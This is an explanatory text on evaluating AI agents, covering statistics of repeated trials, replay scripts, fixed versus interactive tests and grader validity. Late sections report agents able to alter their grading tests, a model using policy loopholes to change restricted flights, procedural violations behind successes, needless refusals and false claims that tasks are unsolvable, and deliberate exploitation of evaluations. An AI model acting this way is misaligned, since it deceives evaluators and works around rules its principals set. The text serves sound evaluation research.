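An agent that succeeds in three trials out of three has an observed success rate of 100%, but its true rate could easily be lower. An agent that succeeds half the time will pass three trials in a row one time in eight. Evaluators express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is called the interval's coverage.

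The simplest formula is the Wald interval. For an observed success rate p̂ in n trials, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When p̂ is 1, the term under the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if three trials had settled the matter. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. With z = 1.96, it has

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

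half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²).

For three successes in three trials, the interval has a centre of 0.72 and a half-width of 0.28, so it runs from about 44% to 100%. The formula pulls the centre towards 50%, more strongly when there are fewer trials.

| Successes | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 13% to 120% | 21% to 94% |
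| 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The 95% Wald interval for two successes in three trials includes success rates above 100%. When all n trials succeed, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), so reaching 90% requires 35 successes in a row.

D'Oro and colleagues compared the Wald and Wilson confidence intervals in a simulation based on results from their own benchmark, where agents passed some cases every time and failed most of the others every time. With three trials per case, the Wald interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time.

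### When a thousand trials are not a thousand coin flips

The Wilson interval works for repeated trials of one case. It doesn't suit pooled results from a whole benchmark, because trials of the same task tend to turn out alike, and so do tasks within one application. An agent that can't use a calendar menu, for example, will fail every task that needs a date, so ten such failures are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

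Zhou and colleagues' programming test shows how much treating repeated trials as independent can distort an interval. A model attempted 99 problems five times each, giving 495 results. For predicting its success on new problems, these carried about as much information as 124 independent results, so an interval calculated from 495 independent results was about half as wide as it should have been. For estimating its success on those 99 problems alone, the same interval was about twice as wide as it should have been, because the calculation counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation.

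D'Oro and colleagues' benchmark, DigiWorld, contains 15 simulated phone apps with 387 scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. Each scenario can appear in many configurations, which can differ in amount, recipient, stored data, colours and starting screen, and the agent can attempt each configuration several times.

The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap draws new samples from the data already collected to estimate how much a result might have varied. If an app has eight scenarios, the program draws eight at random and puts each back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws the configurations within each drawn scenario, and the trials within each drawn configuration, in the same way. Finally, it averages the results within each app and then across the apps. The program repeats this process 1,000 times, and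 the middle 95% of the overall averages form the interval.

They tested this on simulated experiments in which they knew the true score.

| What the bootstrap redraws | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|
| Trials only | 17% |
| Trials and configurations | 56% |
| Trials, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

An evaluator who redraws only trials implicitly assumes that any other set of scenarios would have been equally hard. How much this matters depends on the benchmark. In another simulation by D'Oro and colleagues, where scenarios differed less in difficulty, redrawing only trials gave 60% coverage and the full method gave 100%, so the full method's intervals were wider than necessary. The full method also never redraws the apps, which they treat as a fixed, curated set, so its intervals don't apply to an agent's performance in a sixteenth app.

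### Rankings from a handful of runs

Reinforcement learning researchers faced these problems earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined Atari 100k, a benchmark that measures how well a program can learn each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. Each run meant training the program afresh on every game, so most researchers had reported only three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known methods 100 times each, then drew small sets of runs at random to see what a typical paper might have found.

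The median scores varied so much that a dependable estimate required roughly 50 to 100 runs. The larger sample suggested that a method called DER may be better than another called OTR, although published scores had ranked OTR higher. A third method, CURL, had also appeared to beat DER, but its developers had reported a maximum score instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in a similar way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

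Evaluators of language-model agents often rely on only a few runs, even though they don't have to retrain the model for each one. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two agent harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. For each of the 12 combinations, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread. A new model that scores three points higher than its predecessor in one run of each may therefore be no better.

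A standard approximation gives the number of runs that each of two agents needs:

runs per agent ≈ 16 · (standard deviation between runs)² / (difference to detect)².

The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' data was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes 9 runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. These run counts give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

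Comparing agents on a single task can require more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent harness and model 52 times each on their flight-delay task. Scores from the same combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095. Three attempts were enough to get a better program, but far too few to tell which harness was better. When they compared two harnesses on the same model by averages of three runs, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Detecting the largest difference they saw between harnesses would have taken 39 runs of each harness on one model and 113 on another.

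Some benchmarks give steadier overall scores. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, repeated its tasks five times with ten models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between runs averaged 0.0126, and 82.5% of the pass-or-fail results were the same in all five runs. But overall scores can be steady even when results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model five times. The overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, but on 16 of the 32 test cases the model passed in some runs and failed in others.

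Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this unsteadiness separately from success. For a task with observed success rate p̂, their outcome consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

averaged over tasks. It is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0 if it passes half the time, and 0.36 if it passes four times out of five. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two benchmarks. Newer models were much more accurate, but outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their trials differ more.

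### What enough trials cost

Most evaluations still use few trials. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, mostly record one trial per task, while Terminal-Bench 2.0 records five for each of its 89 tasks. The leaderboard's creators, Kapoor and Stroebl, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials, or a little under $2 each (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025).

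Detecting small differences between models quickly becomes expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles the cost of running models once through several benchmarks, as of June 2026. One pass through SWE-bench Verified cost $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If their scores vary as much as those of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, detecting a two-point difference between them would cost about $15,000, and detecting a one-point difference would cost about $61,000.

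EarlyEval reduces the cost by stopping a trial once its outcome seems clear, for example when an agent keeps making the same edit and getting the same error. A small program trained on other agents' transcripts predicts the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, this saved 26% of the steps and changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 points on average. The results are accurate enough for a rough ranking, but the error is as large as the one-point difference that would have cost $61,000 to detect.

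The money may also be better spent on new tasks than on more trials of existing ones. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, the best number of trials per task grows with the square root of the ratio between the cost of a new task and the cost of a trial. With the variation they measured, one trial is best if new tasks are nearly free, and about five are best if a new task costs 100 times as much as a trial. The best number would be higher for agents whose results on the same task vary more.

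## When does a test need an environment, and when is a fixed question enough?

Interactive trials are expensive, so an evaluator should know what they can measure that a fixed question can't. They should measure how an agent responds to what it observes, but on some well-known agent benchmarks, a program that observes nothing scores at least as well as a leading model.

### A script that never looks at the screen

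D'Oro and colleagues built this program for benchmarks in which agents operate a computer or a phone. For each task, they took a trial in which a leading model had succeeded and recorded its clicks, taps and keystrokes. A script of about one megabyte then repeated the same actions in the same order, without receiving any image of the screen. The recordings came from Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld, and from Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks. (They used 96 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks and left out those that relied on outside services or didn't run dependably.)

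| Benchmark | Starting conditions | Source model | Blind script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Fixed | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Fixed | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Varied | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On OSWorld, the script leads the model by only about two of the 369 tasks, so they are effectively level. On MobileWorld, the script is well ahead. A single successful run is enough to supply a recording, but the model has to succeed again in every trial.

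Suppose the environment is deterministic, a task always starts in the same state, the model succeeds at the task with probability p, and someone records k independent trials.

- If at least one trial succeeds, the script stores its actions. The same actions from the same start lead through the same states, so the script succeeds every time.
- If all k trials fail, the script has nothing to replay. This happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

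The script's chance of success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the model's pass@k on that task. Averaging over tasks gives the same equality for the whole benchmark.

If the model succeeds half the time, five recorded trials give the script a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, chance of success. If the model succeeds only one time in twenty, 59 recorded trials give the script a 95% chance. With enough recordings, the script's expected score approaches 100% on every task that the model can do at all.

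If the right actions for each task in a benchmark always produce the same observations, a stored mapping from each task to a sequence of actions can solve the benchmark. A policy generally needs an entry for every history it might encounter, but in this case it needs only one per step, and the observations in that entry add no information.

Someone still has to find the sequence first, and a model that has never encountered the task can do that only by looking at the screen. D'Oro and colleagues accept that these benchmarks contain carefully designed tasks that test real capabilities, but they object that the score doesn't distinguish a model that found the solution itself from one that saw it in training.

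### Changing the start

DigiWorld independently varies the request, the stored data, the app's appearance and the starting screen, so the average scenario has more than 8,000 configurations. When a script replays recorded taps, most of them then land in the wrong place. The script still completed simple tasks such as showing the contact list or logging out, where the button stays in one position.

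Random variation can also produce broken tasks. An account may hold too little money for the required transfer, or the starting data may already contain the result that the grader checks for. DigiWorld's software therefore checks in advance that each configuration is consistent and that the task is possible and not already complete.

Leading models are sensitive to these changes too. Claude Opus 4.6's success rates differed by an average of 16 percentage points between configurations that differed only in visual style, and 19 points between those that differed only in the details of the request. Part of this is chance, because the averages ignore the direction of each difference, so random variation doesn't cancel out. But a benchmark with a single fixed appearance could not reveal any sensitivity to visual style.

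The full evaluation took 7,740 trials per model. Trials on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost a little under $2 each on average, and at that rate the full evaluation would cost about $14,000 per model.

### What a fixed question does well

A fixed question takes far fewer resources than an environment. Every model gets the same question, a program can mark the answer, and the evaluator can use it to test a single skill. An agent that books the wrong flight may have misread a price, clicked next to a button instead of on it, or forgotten the date. A question about one screenshot can test for one of these faults separately.

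*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) turns situations that agents face into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It draws on 23 existing datasets and has 200 questions in each of five areas: websites and apps, robotics, games, first-person video and spatial planning. A typical app question gives a goal, a screenshot and four possible next actions. The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 58.5% right. No model exceeded 47% on the web and app questions.

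The format helped them find out why. Of the wrong answers they analysed from Gemini 3.1 Pro in that area, 78% came from failing to locate the right element on the screen, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. A developer can act on that more easily than on knowing only that a booking failed.

Exact marking limits which questions can be used, though, and only about 22% of the candidates survived the checks. In one question, the goal was to delete an account with Lyft, a taxi service. The intended answer was to open the Lyft app, but another option opened the full list of apps, from which one can also open Lyft. The annotators removed or rewrote such questions so that each remaining question had one correct answer.

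Real tasks often allow more than one valid next action. *MobiBench* (2025) found an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step of its phone tasks. Many older tests accept only one action for each recorded screenshot, so an agent that picks at random among three equally good actions would be marked wrong on two steps out of three, on average.

One remedy is to accept several actions per step. *OpenCUA* (2025) did this for 100 recorded desktop tasks and found that success on single steps tracked success on whole tasks in a live environment, following a power law. A simple model also gives a power law. If an agent gets each step right with probability s and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a task of n steps with probability sⁿ. Over ten steps, 95% per step gives 60% per task and 90% gives 35%, so a small difference on the fixed questions becomes a large one in the environment. The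 formula doesn't hold for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, and *OpenCUA* expected close agreement between the two kinds of test only when the agent has few steps to spare (its live tests allowed 15).

### Do fixed questions rank agents correctly?

Gupta and colleagues compared their results with SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark in simulated spaces, for 12 models that had taken both. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Without ties, it is

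ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Between their spatial planning questions and SpatialWorld's physical tasks, ρ was 0.895. With 12 models, that means Σd² = 30, so a model typically moved by one or two places.

This is good evidence that fixed questions can rank agents when the questions cover the same skill, but the estimate is imprecise. With 12 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about 0.66 to 0.97. The correlations were lower for the other four areas, so even questions about agents' situations predict less well when the situations are different in kind.

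AgentVQA's ranking agreed less with three general tests: 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (college subjects), 0.59 with GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and 0.44 with ChartQAPro (chart reading). Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that general tests don't reliably predict competence as an agent. The inference is indirect because all four tests use fixed questions, so the comparison doesn't include agents at work.

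*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of task in one benchmark. It is mainly for "System One" models, which choose from listed options in a single pass without writing out their reasoning. Of its 2,919 tasks, 2,300 are fixed questions and 619 involve an environment. Of those 619, 337 are web tasks that use recorded pages, and most of them take the model along a route that is known to work. The other 282 are tool-use tasks, in which a simulator carries out each action the model picks and returns the result.

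Scores for four of the 21 models show how far the kinds of task can diverge.

| Model | General knowledge (fixed questions) | Hard tool-use tasks | Hard web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-Flash-9B | 96 | 32 | 25 |
| Decider-27B | 95 | 67 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90 | 68 | 48 |
| StartLux Instant | 88 | 54 | 31 |

Clef-Flash-9B has the highest knowledge score of the 21 models but less than half of GPT-6 Luna's score on hard tool use. Across all 21, the rank correlation between knowledge and hard tool use, calculated from the published scores, is 0.64. Hard questions about safety rules are also fixed, but their correlation with hard tool use is 0.84. For the hard web tasks, which use recorded pages, it is 0.95, so the models rank in nearly the same order on both.

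The wide range of models, from a tiny one that scores 0 on hard tool use to GPT-6 Sol, raises both numbers. Almost any test would separate those two, and a high correlation across all the models is little help to an evaluator choosing between Decider-27B and GPT-6 Luna. The models also chose every action from a menu, so they did not have to generate their own.

### The same cases in both forms

Tasks in different areas differ in more than interaction, so it is cleaner to compare fixed and interactive versions of the same cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) did this with 100 cases. In the fixed version, the model received all the evidence and a proposed action, and had to judge whether the action was right. In the interactive version, it had to find the evidence and work out the action itself. A DeepSeek model scored 95.0% on the fixed version and 52.0% on the interactive one.

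The 43-point gap exaggerates the effect of interaction. Every proposed action in the fixed version was valid, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. A second experiment, with 99 scenarios, balanced the right answers and gave the model an action to judge in both versions, so the only difference was that the interactive version required the model to fetch the evidence. The fixed version still produced higher scores in five of six set-ups, but the gaps were much smaller. In the sixth, a GLM model scored higher in the interactive version (83.8% against 73.7%), partly because 23 of its replies to the fixed questions were in an invalid format. Having to fetch evidence seems to have lowered scores much less than having to work out what to do with it.

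*InteractiveWorld* (2026) converted 120 interactive assistant tasks into recorded image sequences, each with a short question, such as where two bottles are. Eight models scored higher on the recorded version. But a model could solve many tasks in only one of the two forms, and for some of these it was the interactive form, so the recorded tasks were not simply an easier version of the same test.

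### Knowing a place and getting things done in it

A fixed question can also come after the interaction. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out 224 tasks, such as fetching an object from behind a locked door, in 30 text-based game worlds. Their method, Task2Quiz, then quizzed the agents with 1,967 questions in all about where things were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock, and whether a box was locked.

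| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the most tasks scored lowest on the quiz, and the one that completed the fewest scored highest. GLM-4.6 completed 100% of tasks in the smallest worlds but fewer as the worlds grew, while its quiz score stayed fairly stable. An agent can follow a route to its goal without learning much else about the building, or know the building and still fail to carry out a long plan.

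The marking may partly explain the reversal. If an agent never had the chance to learn a fact, for example because it never entered the room, the correct answer was that the question couldn't be answered. An agent that got stuck early would have faced more such questions, which may have been easier. The scores therefore don't show for certain that Qwen3-32B knew more about the worlds than GPT-5.1.

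All four models did poorly on hidden properties, getting between 28% and 44% correct. An agent can find out that a box is locked only by trying to open it, and agents that go straight for their goal have no reason to try. An evaluator who described every box to the agents would not discover that they skip this step.

### When a model can act on an old question

So far, the fixed version of a test has usually produced higher scores, but sometimes the version with an environment does. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* has a third class of benchmarks, "modified-agentic", besides agentic and non-agentic ones. These are mostly coding benchmarks that began as single-pass tests, but their results change measurably once a model can use files, run programs and try again.

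Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, shows the effect outside ordinary programming. Harbor's version has 576 puzzles from 96 generators and lets agents write code to compute the answers. These agents score substantially higher than models that have to answer directly. The puzzles and correct answers are the same, but a model that can't do a long calculation reliably may be able to write a program to do it. A low score without tools is therefore weak evidence that an agent with tools will fail. Code would presumably help much less on questions of pure recall.

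Harbor's large comparison is also relevant to how many separate tests one needs. Across 54 benchmarks and 16 combinations of model and software, a single shared factor explained most of the variation in scores. The analysts picked 12 benchmarks, and each of the others had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them. Some specialised benchmarks, such as a test of financial research, were hard to predict from the rest. All the models worked through agent software, even on questions from fixed tests, so the comparison shows that agent scores predict one another, but not whether unaided answers would predict them.

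### Two conditions

The experiments suggest a criterion. A test needs an environment when both of these are true:

1. The right action depends on what the agent observes along the way.
2. What the agent observes depends on its own earlier actions.

If the first condition fails, some fixed sequence of actions is as good as any policy, and the evaluator can simply ask for the sequence. One can measure how far it holds as

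value of observing = best expected score of any policy − best expected score of any fixed sequence of actions.

Suppose a website shows one of three calendar designs at random, and each needs different clicks. An agent that looks at the page can always succeed, while the best fixed sequence of clicks works one time in three, so observing raises the success rate by 67 percentage points. If the design never changes, observing adds nothing for an agent that already knows the clicks. On a real benchmark, we can roughly estimate how much observing helps by replaying a model's recorded actions without looking at the screen. On DigiWorld, the replay scored 38.8 points below the model that produced the actions, and on OSWorld it scored no lower.

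If only the second condition fails, the evaluator can record the observations and give them to the system being tested. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt sees the same parts whatever it decides, so photographs of them make a fair test. The parcel driver who can't see whether the ford is flooded is a borderline case. "The ford is flooded; which road do you take?" works as a fixed question. But if the driver has to decide whether to spend twenty minutes going to look, this question supplies a fact that the driver might have failed to find out.

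When both conditions hold, fixed questions can still test parts of the job, but every model faces situations that somebody else reached. In a live environment, a poor agent soon gets into situations that a good agent's recording doesn't contain, such as a half-completed form with the wrong date, and its score depends partly on whether it can recover.

For the booking agent, an evaluator could begin with a few hundred quick questions about reading fare tables and finding buttons on screenshots. A model that can't find the search button is unlikely to book anything by clicking. Models that pass should then try to make bookings on a simulated site whose dates, prices and layout change between trials, with some trials starting after a mistake has been made.

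## How can success be judged when there is no single correct output?

Two agents on the same simulated booking site can click through different pages, choose different flights and both do what the traveller asked. The evaluator needs a grader that recognises success in either case. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name two conditions for a sound test:

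- Task validity: an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability that the evaluator wants to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grader passes a trial if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.

A score is good evidence of ability only if both conditions hold. If either fails, the test can be too lenient or too strict, as these booking examples show.

| | Too lenient | Too strict |
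|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | The cheapest flight is always at the top of the page | The site blocks every visitor after ten clicks |
| Outcome validity fails | The grader only looks for the words "your flight is booked" | Two flights share the lowest price, and the grader accepts only one |

A script that passes by replaying recorded clicks is another failure of task validity.

τ-bench, the customer service test that introduced pass^k, contains requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. They make up 38% of its airline tasks. Since the right response leaves the database unchanged, an agent that does nothing at all passes every one of them. Its score of 38% beats the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o.

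Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. They measured the effect of several faults.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing passes the impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents could alter the tests that graded them | Up to 100 points too high |
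| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader accepted irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 problems | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show how much an agent could gain from the fault, and most agents on the leaderboards presumably gained much less. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from re-examining the work of real systems.

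Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for developers. Its items include clearing away what earlier trials left behind, keeping reference answers out of the agent's reach and accepting different wordings of a correct answer. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security test, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 points. One check had looked for a certain command in a log without confirming that the database had run it, and that fault alone had raised the score by 32.5 points.

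### Tests that reject correct repairs

Careful human review doesn't always prevent such faults. Three experts examined each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 trials. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

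- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, so they required details of one particular solution. One set of tests calls a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A correct repair that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, so they checked for things the description never requested. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.
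- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%, and a score much above 84% would have been suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software, which included a setting that the tests required but the problem description omitted. When passing a test depends on an unstated detail, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that has to work it out.

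OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Of the 731 tasks, supervised AI agents identified 200 as broken, and human engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete repairs pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best model therefore failed only about 20% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark.

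In both benchmarks, the tests came from developers who had written them to check one particular change. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### Three ways to grade a refund

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations describes three kinds of grader that could judge the result.

A code-based grader can check that the database records a refund, that the amount is no more than $100 and that the agent verified the customer's identity. It is fast and cheap to run, and it always returns the same grade for the same evidence. But it can't check whether the agent explained the decision clearly, and it may reject a good result that its author didn't foresee.

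A model-based grader, often called a judge, is a language model that reads the transcript and applies written criteria. It can assess the explanation and the agent's tone, but it costs more and may give different verdicts on the same conversation. Evaluators usually check the other two kinds of grader against human experts' judgments, but experts are slow and expensive, so they can seldom grade every trial.

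In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 trials from four benchmarks. The official verdict was wrong in 18.5% of the trials. On the retail section of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 11 of 112 verdicts were wrong. Eight were false failures, in which the agent had actually succeeded, and three were false passes. In one false pass, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human without making either return. The trial passed because the database was unchanged and no check required the returns.

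An error in the answer key caused the grader to fail a correct reply. A customer who was cancelling two flight bookings asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and replied $708, but the grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the bookings the customer was cancelling.

The benchmark with the highest error rate (30.5%) used a model as its judge. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran its 95 tasks 23 times with the same agent, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of this variation comes from the agent, but the judge also writes a new list of criteria for every task in every run.

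Comparing graders directly requires having them grade the same trials. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and shop customers. Im and a second person labeled 120 of them. The table shows estimates of how often each grader would agree with the human verdicts across all the conversations.

| Grader | Was the request handled correctly? | Did the agent follow the policy? |
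|---|---|---|
| Program comparing the final database with a reference | 82% | 65% |
| Program checking only whether a change was expected and whether one happened | 77% | 60% |
| Model judge | 58% | 67% |
| Model judge with the policy document | 62% | 67% |
| Always answering "yes" | 57% | 69% |

When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, yet it was barely better than always answering "yes". Nearly all of its errors were conversations that it passed but the humans would have failed. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change it should not have made, such as refunding a customer who wasn't entitled to a refund. Both programs caught all 11, but the judge passed every one, with or without the policy document.

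The judge in the table was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and rather old model. The strongest judge Im tried passed six of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A better model may therefore still make errors, but different ones. The programs also had information that a real shop lacks, since the benchmark specified in advance which requests called for a change.

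The two people disagreed as well. Their verdicts on whether the agent handled the request correctly matched 84% of the time. On whether it followed the policy, they matched 65% of the time, and 74% after a meeting to align their criteria. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

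Both annotators called most conversations compliant, so they would have agreed on about 63% by chance. That gives κ = (0.742 − 0.628) / (1 − 0.628), or about 0.31. For whether the agent handled the request correctly, κ was 0.69. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task. By that standard, these policies were too unclear to grade against, and no automatic grader could have corrected for that.

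Combining graders often makes sense. In a benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built, programs check the facts first. A model then judges only matters such as tone, and it can't overrule a failed check. The verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases and were too strict in the other 19. The comparison with older benchmarks isn't entirely fair, because the team designed these new tasks for this kind of grading. For the refund, a program would decide whether the right customer got the right amount, a model would rate the explanation, and a person would review a sample of both.

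### The airline's loophole

In the airline section of τ²-bench, the policy doesn't let customers change the flights on a basic economy ticket, so the grader counts refusal as the correct response when a simulated customer asks for a change. But the same policy lets any passenger move to a higher cabin, and lets passengers in higher cabins change their flights. In some trials, Claude Opus 4.5 used these rules to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. In others, it cancelled the booking and made a new one. The grader marked these trials as failures.

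Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade insightful and legitimate, but acknowledges that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as gaming the rules. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, is more critical and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, because the model reached a result the policy was meant to prevent.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping the original score. An airline can sell basic economy cheaply partly because passengers can't change it, and a manager would soon object if an employee showed every caller a way around that rule. If the benchmark measures whether an agent follows a company's policy, understanding the policy's purpose is part of that ability. Fixed grading also keeps scores comparable over time, and a developer that wants to revise a test its own model failed has a conflict of interest.

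On the other hand, an agent can only work with the policy it receives, and this one permits each step. The customer pays for the upgrade, so the airline also benefits. The original grading also gives full marks to an agent that refuses because it never noticed the rule about cabins, so it can reward less careful reading.

Anthropic made a corrected version of the section and submitted the changes to the benchmark's developers.

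| Model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The corrections covered several faults, so only part of the increase comes from the loophole. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original but are ten points apart on the corrected version, while Opus 4.1, which had scored lower than Sonnet 4.5, now matches it. Anthropic advises against using the original section to compare models.

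Anthropic also found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly stated that its purpose was to prevent changes by any route. If the airline wants the agent to refuse, rewriting the policy this way seems the best repair, because the agent and the grader then use the same rule. If the airline is willing to sell the upgrade, the grader should accept it. In either case, an evaluator can publish the original score next to the new one.

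### What the final state leaves out

A grader that checks only for the right reservation will pass an agent that also cancelled another of the traveller's bookings. To catch such side effects, Zhu and colleagues' checklist has the grader also check the parts of the database that should not have changed. Other problems, such as a skipped identity check or a lucky guess at the cheapest flight, show up only in the transcript.

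*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ²-bench trials in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, and found that the model broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). Some rules matter less than others, and one common violation, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, was probably harmless. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct final state that an agent reached by violating the procedure, and found it in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

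But a grader that requires particular steps will reject good work. Anthropic found that checking for an exact sequence of actions makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers didn't expect. It recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. The two positions are compatible if the grader enforces only rules that matter in themselves. A shop has good reason to require an identity check before a refund, but it probably doesn't care whether the agent looks up the order or the policy first.

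Transcripts also help to explain failures. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports on 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, an average of ten attempts per model on each task. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy violation detector in 30%. Several gave up easily on hard tasks, stating in about 30% of their messages that the task could not be solved with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn.

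In a table of pass rates, a refusal looks like a lack of ability. Suppose an agent passes 45% of all its runs and refuses the task in 10%. It then passed 50% of the runs in which it tried the task. The first figure is more useful to a customer who wants the work done, while the second is closer to what someone needs if they worry about what the model could do once somebody got past its refusals.

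Many of the transcripts are as long as a novel, so nobody can read them all. Evaluators have to search them with programs and other models, which can make the same kinds of errors as any other grader.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also pass by getting around the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pass unearned if the agent didn't show the ability the task was meant to test. Some unearned passes are just poor work that a weak grader accepted. The paper counts an unearned pass as a violation only if the transcript shows that the agent knowingly exploited or deceived the evaluation in a way relevant to its grade.

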